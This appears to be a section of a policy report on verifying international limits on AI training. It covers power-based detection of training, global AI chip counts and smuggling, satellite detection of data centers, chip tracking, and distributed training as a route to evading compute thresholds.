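On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power during the update to the model's weights, which spends much of its time moving data through memory. Across a data center, the sign is a rhythm in power use. Thousands of chips calculate together, draw less power while they exchange results, and start again, roughly once a second. Kimpson and colleagues found that a meter taking two readings a second was fast enough to detect this rhythm. A satellite could not detect it, because it photographs the site only for a moment as it passes overhead.

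A meter of this kind would be more intrusive than satellite observation but less so than a full inspection. Someone would have to install and protect it on the inspected country's territory, but it could sit on an incoming cable, well away from the chips. It would reveal little beyond the times when the site was busy and the broad type of work it was doing.

Disguising a training run made it take longer in these studies. Gargiulo and Kulp's operators lost 28 to 69 percent of their training speed. The strongest disguise against the facility meter did not slow the chips down, but small experiments suggested that the model would need 93 to 267 percent more computation to learn as much. On the same cluster, a three-month run would then take about 6 to 11 months. Even if a power meter failed to identify the run immediately, the delay caused by disguising it could give other governments more time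 to find it by other means.

Large clusters would make false alarms a problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3 percent of the time. If that rate held for each chip in a cluster of 100,000, a single check would wrongly flag about 3,000. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but the same frequency across 100,000 chips would mean about 270,000 alarms a day. A verifier could ignore scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that set off alarms together, as they should in a large training run. None of these studies tested that on a real cluster.

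The conditions were also easier than they would be under a treaty. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp's had at most 21 billion, while frontier models may have a trillion or more. Rahman and Tajdari's method needs protected hardware, because otherwise an operator could falsify the chips' reports. The facility meter responds to any load with a rhythm like training's, and the researchers partly constructed the simulated inference it had to reject.

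Kimpson's approach depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake. But if an operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. The verifier would therefore need firm control over how the recording was made.

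Telling training from inference is also only part of the task. Under an agreement with a compute threshold, most training is legal, so the verifier has to know how many chips worked on the same model and for how long. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification too coarse to complete any part of verification on its own. Classification would be more useful under a halt on large training runs, or at a site whose owner has declared it inference-only.

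### Reinforcement learning

Developers increasingly use methods that combine training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and an update makes successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can account for much of the computing. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among its types of training, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as they converge.

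The existing detectors might still recognize the updates. But updates could be much further apart in reinforcement learning than in the training these studies recorded, so a verifier might have to watch for minutes instead of seconds. A developer may also use separate chips for the attempts and the updates, and most of the cluster would then appear to be doing ordinary inference. Network taps might work better here, because the chips that produce the attempts need new parameters after each round of updates, while chips that serve customers can use the same parameters for weeks.

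Negotiators would also have to decide which operations count toward the threshold. Suppose a training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, nine-tenths of it to generate attempts for the model to learn from. The run counts as 10²⁷ FLOP if the treaty includes the attempts, but only 10²⁶ if it does not. Including them would require the verifier to distinguish attempts made for training from answers given to customers, even though the computation can be identical. A company might also answer a customer's question and use the exchange to train its next model months later. Measurements taken while the chip produced the answer could not reveal this later use, so the verifier would need records of how the company used the data.

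## Could chips that already exist be gathered at a site nobody has declared?

Meters and inspections can show what chips are doing only at sites the verifier knows about. A government that wanted to break an agreement could instead put chips in an undeclared building. The ABM Treaty's parties faced little danger of this in 1972, because each knew about the other's few large radars and neither could move one secretly. AI chips are small and easy to transport, and companies have already bought millions of them.

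### How many chips exist, and who owns them

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, uses data from Epoch AI to estimate that the world has 20.2 million AI chips. It reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese customers, whom Epoch AI counts as one group, and about 3.4 million belong to other owners, some of them unknown.

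These numbers are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. The difference matters because an inspector counts physical chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips equal 126 H100s, while the 110,000 GB200s in Colossus 2's first cluster equal about 278,000. One million H100-equivalents could therefore be more than three million A100s or about 400,000 GB200s.

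The total of 20.2 million is also out of date, because it covers sales only to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, updated in November 2026, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 41 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter.

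AI chips are numerous, but a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Declarations from these five companies, all American, could therefore cover most of the stock. This is the closest AI chips come to meeting the condition of small numbers at the start. The concentration may not last, since Nvidia said that other customers led its growth in the quarter ending January 2026.

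The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Epoch's ownership data, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. The two figures for China cover different periods and count different things, but the gap between them suggests how uncertain the Chinese total is.

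Epoch AI traced the 15.7 million chips only loosely, without following individual chips from the factory to a buyer. For Nvidia's chips, it divided the company's revenue among customers using analysts' estimates, financial reports and capital spending. It concluded, for example, that Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue. This is good evidence that Microsoft owns a very large number of chips, but not of where any of them are.

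Public data reveal a chip's probable owner far more often than its location. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a data set of more than 500 systems, compiled from public information, which its researchers estimated covered 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Epoch AI's newer data on large sites cover about 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. The best public data set therefore omits the locations of more than half of that capacity, although the owners are probably not hiding most of them.

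### How large a hidden cluster could be

Koopmanschap and Barten use the ownership figures to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for and limit a hidden cluster to about that size.

A limit of one million H100-equivalents is not very reassuring, because a cluster that size would be ten times as large as the one that trained Grok 4. Running at half its peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in less than twelve days.

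The real maximum is probably lower for anyone who has to collect the chips from their current owners, because the unattributed chips are scattered among many companies, some of them well known. Epoch AI puts Tesla in this group, for example, to keep its charts readable. Judging by the two Colossus sites, a million H100-equivalents in one place would also need roughly 850 to 1,400 megawatts of IT power. The largest known AI data center in June 2025 had 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

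But the limit could also be too low, because it assumes that chips with a known owner will not end up at a hidden site. The owner might be violating the agreement itself or acting on its government's orders. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents could use 2 percent of them to equip a cluster the size of Grok 4's. Inspectors who had counted the chips at its declared sites would notice the gap, but sales figures would not reveal it, because the company would still own the same number of chips.

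The total is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold in each direction for a given type of chip and quarter. Some of these errors cancel in the total, but a 5 percent error in the total of 20.2 million would be as large as the whole remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten use as their limit. The count also leaves out chips from smaller designers and most chips sold before 2022.

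The parties to an agreement could do better by requiring manufacturers to open their shipping records and owners to declare what they hold. The verifier would then calculate:

unaccounted chips = chips delivered − chips declared and confirmed − chips confirmed destroyed

Even with good records, a verifier would find it hard to be sure that fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents were missing. It would have to account for 99.5 percent of a stock of 20.2 million, or nearly 99.8 percent of a stock of 41 million.

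Existing chips would take a long time to wear out. Epoch AI says that AI chips generally last "several years", though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in use. Sales have grown so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of the stock. If chips lasted five years, most of those in existence in late 2026 would therefore still work in 2030. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total, and a verifier should not do so without proof that they were destroyed, since an owner may retire a chip that still works.

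### What smuggling shows about keeping track of chips

Experience with export controls gives some idea of how many chips can go missing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and more than six times the size of the cluster that trained Grok 4.

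Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It first listed cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had left legal channels. The chips in these cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, although in the indictment they explicitly traced only $510 million worth to China. In the other, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips may not have gone to China, and courts have not ruled on most of the allegations.

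Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggling, but allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Its central estimate was about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the quantity each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

Other estimates are similar. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of their model. Epoch AI's assumption about the detection rate also rests partly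 on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

Even if the lowest plausible figure is right, hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents can change hands before the authorities find out, but that doesn't mean anyone has gathered them in one place. Journalists found many sellers handling dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, which suggests that the chips went to many buyers.

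Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to stop it. That would change if China joined an agreement, because it would then have to account for the chips on its territory, including the smuggled ones. This could help a great deal against private smugglers, but not if the government itself wanted to hide chips.

Smuggling would also make it harder to tell an honest declaration from a dishonest one. A government may not know who holds the smuggled chips in its country, so it might be unable to give a complete inventory even if it wanted to. Other governments would find a gap of several hundred thousand H100-equivalents and have to decide whether the government didn't know where the chips were or was hiding a cluster. The Krasnoyarsk radar caused a similar argument, but both sides agreed that it existed.

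### How small a site can a search find?

If an inventory cannot account for every chip, the verifier has to look for buildings that might hold the missing ones. An analyst can learn a lot about a known site from its cooling equipment, but finding an undeclared site means picking it out from all the other buildings in a country.

The main public evidence on how well this works comes from the researcher Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

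Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10-megawatt figure is based on this one study. The study shows that sites of that size can be detected, but intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a lower limit, since a method that finds half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

To search a whole country, a classifier needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of one million buildings, analysts would have 10,000 false leads, while the whole world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim, who made that estimate in 2023, had only 70 percent confidence in the range and thought it was probably an undercount, because their sources missed Chinese facilities and those that companies run for themselves. The false leads would still greatly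 outnumber the real data centers, so analysts would need other evidence to narrow them down.

Koopmanschap and Barten also considered what happens as a site gets smaller. The table summarizes their findings for sites whose owners are not trying to hide them. The power figure in the first row is extrapolated from their ratio of about one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it |
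|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Good |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Fairly good |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it stands out because it has unusually heavy cooling for a building that size. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its cooling stands out less because 43 percent of American commercial buildings have air-conditioning units of the kind it needs.

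Other methods have similar trouble with small sites. Electricity records can reveal a building that draws constant power day and night, but the verifier would need the utility's cooperation. Factories, hospitals and bitcoin mines also use power around the clock. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the building, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for starting a search.

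Combining detection methods helps, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still have unusual electricity bills. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, but that the odds of detection fall sharply for smaller sites.

Deliberate concealment would weaken detection further. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier could not completely rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They think concealment could increase by about tenfold the size a site must reach before a verifier can be confident of finding it. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and they list concealment among the questions that need more research.

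### Whether small hidden sites matter

A hidden site is dangerous only if it can do something the agreement forbids. Whether it can depends on the agreement's compute threshold, and proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Building the Pause Button*, a proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁵. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set it at 10²⁷, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

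The next table shows how long a single site would take to reach each ceiling if its chips ran at half their peak speed, assuming a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100-equivalent.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 8 months | 63 years |
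| 100 | 8 months | 6 years | More than 600 years |

With a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, satellites could do much of the monitoring. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need six years to exceed the ceiling, which would give other governments time to hear about it from an employee or notice an odd purchase. A well-hidden site with close to 100,000 H100-equivalents would be harder to catch in time, because it could exceed the ceiling in under a year.

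With a ceiling of 10²⁴, searching for buildings would be nearly useless, because a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit in about three weeks and would look much like a supermarket from above. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would therefore require monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s. No satellite could find a cluster that small, so the rule has to depend on knowing where the chips went.

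These times are for one site working alone. A developer who could spread a run over several hidden sites would need less at each.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Some researchers would monitor chips more than buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends watching both but says tracking chips would probably be more reliable. Secret data centers may be hard to find, whereas very few companies can make advanced chips.

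The chip supply chain looks more like the radars of 1972 than data centers do. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

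Under the proposed system, inspectors would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until workers installed it in a monitored data center. The parties would normally refuse to let chips leave the system, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Cameras could then confirm that the installed chips stayed in place. New chips might also report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay in a chip's reply limits how far away it can be. This would require better security than today's chips have, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location.

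The size of a hidden site matters much less for this method. An inspector at a factory can count a chip whether its buyer plans to use it in a cluster of 100 or 100,000. Small thefts would still be a problem, particularly if the agreement set a low threshold.

Nvidia's revenue shows how many chips it sold, but Epoch AI estimates that hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents were still smuggled to buyers the United States had tried to exclude. Production records would not have prevented this, because the chips disappeared after the first sale. Tracking would have to follow each chip to the data center and continue for as long as the chip worked.

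Inspectors would also need access to factories in China, because inspectors in Taiwan could not be sure of counting every chip that Chinese factories made. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed, according to Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether tracking is technically feasible, not whether governments and companies would accept it.

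The greatest limitation of tracking chips from the factory is that it misses those that have already left. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip went into a monitored facility, the parties would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But that search would have to cover tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and any chips it missed could stay hidden for as long as they lasted.

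How much this matters depends partly on future chip production. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made after tracking began would account for about 60 percent of the total after one year and 85 percent after two. The older, untracked chips would become a small part of the world's computing capacity, but they could still carry out a forbidden training run as well as before, because a run of a given size takes the same computation no matter how many chips other people own.

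Under an agreement that stopped the production of AI chips, older chips would remain almost the entire stock. Tracking new chips would therefore help least with the strictest agreements. Tracking is most useful if it starts early because, at the recent growth rate, each year adds more computing capacity than all previous years combined. Governments could begin before they had agreed on any limit to training, which would leave fewer chips to look for later.

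To track chips already in circulation, a verifier would have to rely on sales records, owners' declarations and physical counts, while intelligence agencies looked for any missing chips. Engineers might be able to attach a second processor that reports an existing chip's location, but the owner would first have to hand over the chip.

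## Does training spread over many sites remove the need for a large one?

One hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need six years to perform 10²⁷ operations, but a developer who could divide the work among several would finish much sooner, and satellites might then have no large building to find. The ABM Treaty's parties could rely on watching large radars because nobody could defend a whole country without them. Large data centers are less necessary for training, since Google has trained a model across four regions of the United States and volunteers have trained others over the internet. But the known volunteer runs are far smaller than frontier ones, and dividing a run does not reduce the total number of chips it needs.

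### Why training needs fast connections

Developers usually divide training by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every step, the groups average the changes each would make to the parameters. They all apply the same average, so the copies stay identical, and no group can start the next step until the average arrives. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips may update each other several times a second. A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split each copy among several chips, which must exchange intermediate results within every step.

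AI data centers have special networks for traffic between chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same cluster tens of gigabytes per second. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits (tens of megabytes) per second, about a thousandth of what the links between servers carry.

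Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) in the usual way over home connections. With an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last some 5,000 years.

Keeping every chip in step also means that one broken chip can stop all the others. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to develop looser ways of coordinating chips, whether or not anyone wants to hide a training run.

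### Exchanging results less often

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. Each site then works out how far its parameters have moved, and the sites average these differences:

average change = sum over all sites of (parameters before − parameters after) ÷ number of sites

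The sites use the average to update the parameters they all started from, then begin another round. The method works better if each update also carries over some of the direction of earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 160 seconds. The table assumes each training step takes 10 seconds.

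| Illustration | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Computing between exchanges | 10 seconds | 5,000 seconds |
| Time for one transfer | 160 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Time added to the run | 1,600% | About 3% |
| A run that needs three months of computing | More than four years | Three months and three days |

The illustration assumes one transfer per exchange, with chips idle during it. A common way of averaging results moves about twice the model's size through each site's link, which would double the delay. But newer methods let the chips keep computing during the transfer. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the model into 24 parts. Each site sends one part at every step while it continues to train, without waiting for slower sites. In a simulation of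 eight data centers, this needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training.

Developers can also compress what they send. In the method that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues describe in *Covenant-72B* (2026), each participant divides its changes to the model into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent takes 14 bits (12 for its position in the block and 2 for its value), compared with 32 bits at full precision. Sending fewer changes, with fewer bits for each, reduces the traffic by a factor of 146. The participant saves the changes it left out and adds them to later rounds.

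These savings make the trained model somewhat worse. Copies that train on different data drift apart, and their average can be worse than any of them. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the computation by 1.5. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation to match a run at one site. The penalty seems to be smaller for larger models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well when trained on eight separate groups of chips as with ordinary training, but nobody has published such a test at the size of a frontier model.

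### Volunteers on the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities of volunteers that train models over the internet from large companies that link several of their own clusters. These raise different problems for an agreement, because the volunteers have small sites and slow connections, while the companies' sites are easy to see.

In 2024, Prime Intellect, a company that organizes training over the internet, ran one of the first large projects of this kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Participants trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI estimated that the finished model was about as capable as a conventional model with 1.5 billion parameters trained with a similar amount of computation.

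Covenant-72B, from 2026, is the largest volunteer training run found for this report. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join or leave. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used nearly twice as much training data. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The comparison is rough because the models learned from different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

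Pluralis Research ran a project open to smaller participants. Most of its 330 contributors used consumer graphics cards, and each held only part of the model. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days. According to Avraham and colleagues, who built the system, it processed 63 percent as much data per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster, so such a cluster could have done the same work with about five-eighths of the computing power.

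| Volunteer run | Parameters | Participants and connection | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of eight H100s, over the internet | 6 × 10²² FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | A changing group, each with at least eight B200s, over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors, at hundreds of megabits per second | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP |

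The last figure uses the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Even Covenant-72B used only about a thousandth of the computation that went into Grok 4.

The gap between decentralized and frontier training runs has been closing. In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the computation used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to prevent this, but doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, which would buy roughly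 a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a frontier run. Epoch AI concludes that volunteers are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

An agreement with a low ceiling would have to deal with volunteer networks sooner, because one the size of Folding@home could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. But volunteer projects have to recruit in public. Pluralis has a public dashboard and a central service that admits participants, and Covenant-72B coordinates its participants through a public blockchain. A government could identify the organizers without satellites, although it might not be able to reach participants in other countries.

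### Companies that link large campuses

Companies can spread a training run over distant sites and still use the usual method if they build fast enough connections between the sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

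*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has since trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States without special connections. The training used 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing lines between data centers can provide, and was more than 20 times faster than ordinary training would have been over the same connections. In tests of the method on Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. Google might have chosen tests that favor its own method, but the loss in performance does appear small at this size.

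Companies spread their training mainly to get enough electricity, since a utility may be able to supply a few hundred megawatts in each of several places but not several gigawatts in one. Epoch AI worked out a design for a 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would need 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable and would exchange results after every step, about once every five seconds.

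Light would take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, but transferring the data would be harder. To train a model with 72 trillion parameters, each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that such a network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day training run by at most five days.

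The design assumes that the model can learn efficiently from 1.1 billion tokens per step, far more than developers are known to have used. Epoch AI's earlier *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* warned that moving data between chips would limit runs above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP unless developers could greatly increase the data in each step. The 10-gigawatt run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so it depends on that increase.

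Linked campuses are not much harder for satellites to find than single ones. Every site in Epoch AI's design would draw at least 300 megawatts, about thirty times the size at which satellites have reliably found data centers. Crews would also have to bury cable along thousands of kilometers of highway. The greater risk is that an agreement might limit the size of each site without covering the connections between sites. Under a 500-megawatt limit, a company could link ten 400-megawatt campuses for a 4-gigawatt training run without breaking the rule.

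### Hiding a run at many small sites

A government or company that wanted to evade an agreement could use many small sites, as the volunteers did, but with a large company's budget. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) simulates a developer who keeps each site too small to require registration and connects the sites over ordinary internet lines. Robi Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty has the strictest registration rule, so the paper partly tests the institute's own proposal.

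The simulation suggests that this developer could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with less than $2 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. Two of the proposed thresholds are 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the largest run in the results, so Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed threshold is too strong. By Rahman's adjustment for quality, the 10²⁶ run would also produce a model only as good as one trained at a single site with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

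The largest runs are also the least certain part of the simulation. Rahman used experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters to estimate the loss of efficiency, and some predictions involve up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run of this type, Covenant-72B, was completed by volunteers and used about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training data. These doubts matter less for a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only about twice the compute used for Covenant-72B.

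A longer training run would let an evader use fewer chips, but it would also give inspectors and informants more time to discover the run. Under today's conditions, a developer gains little by training for more than about four and a half months, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake the run. If an agreement slowed progress, Rahman estimates that a run of up to two years might be worthwhile. Rahman finds that even a six-month run would be enough to exceed the lower thresholds by a wide margin.

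Spreading a run also increases the number of chips it needs. Epoch AI's figures suggest that efficiency falls by a factor of 1.5 with every eightfold increase in the number of sites. At that rate, twenty sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each could do the equivalent of a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about seven months. Together they would hold 200,000, nearly twice as many as a single site would need to finish in the same time. With sites of 1,000, which look much like supermarkets from above, the developer would need about 350 sites and three times as many chips as at a single site.

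Spreading training over many sites takes more chips in total, which helps a verifier who counts chips. Inspectors would have to account for about 99.7 percent of a world stock of 41 million H100-equivalents to rule out the single large site, but only 99.1 percent to rule out the 350 small ones. A verifier who searches for buildings would be worse off, because each small site would be harder to find than the large one. The small sites would also use more power in total, but no single grid connection would stand out.

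More sites also require more people to buy, install and repair the equipment, and any of them might talk. Finding one site could lead inspectors to others. Rahman rates several countermeasures by how well they would work against private developers and against states:

| Countermeasure | Against a private developer | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
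| Whistleblower programs | High | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Registration of sites with a lot of chip memory | Medium | Medium |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

No measure in the table gets a high rating against a state. The ratings are judgments, but the difference between the two columns is plausible. A company would struggle to spend billions of dollars on chips without its suppliers or bank noticing, while a government can keep its purchases secret and punish employees who talk.

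Traffic monitoring has a low rating even though the sites have to communicate throughout the run. Small sites that use a DiLoCo-type method may send less data than an ordinary home connection can carry, and the data are encrypted. Linked campuses that exchange results after every step, by contrast, need enormous dedicated cables. Rahman thinks more research might find a way to detect the small sites' traffic but expects the evader to have the advantage.

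Stopping a distributed run could be harder than stopping one at a single site. Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo to keep training when some chips fail. In a simulation of frequent failures among 1.2 million chips, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time with the chips split into eight groups, compared with 27 percent for ordinary training and 58 percent for a version of ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips. The same design would let a run continue after inspectors had closed one of its sites. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation.

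Google's method can also combine different generations of chips in one training run. An evader could use this to add older chips that left the factory before tracking began to newer ones, which would keep the untracked chips useful for longer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if these methods keep improving, frontier training might become physically undetectable within a decade. It also discusses a broader objection from a skeptic named Mueller, that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling all computers and networks. This is an overstatement for the largest runs, which still need billions of dollars' worth of specialized chips from a few manufacturers. The objection is stronger for small runs such as Pluralis-8B, where most of the computers had consumer graphics cards, which many proposals for tracking AI chips would not cover.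 But that run would have to be almost 40 times larger to reach even the lowest proposed ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Counting linked sites together

Some rules treat a cluster as a set of chips with fast connections. A United States executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 led to a proposed reporting rule for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The four regions where Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model would not form one cluster by that definition, because the links between them carried at most 5 gigabits per second.

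Lowering the figure would help only for a while. In the trillion-parameter illustration, sending 2 terabytes every 5,000 seconds takes an average of 3.2 gigabits per second. Covenant-72B's compression would cut that to about 44 megabits per second, less than a typical American home can upload. A limit low enough to stop such a run would also interfere with many lawful services. Al Ramiah and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, already consider networking restrictions "increasingly questionable" for this reason.

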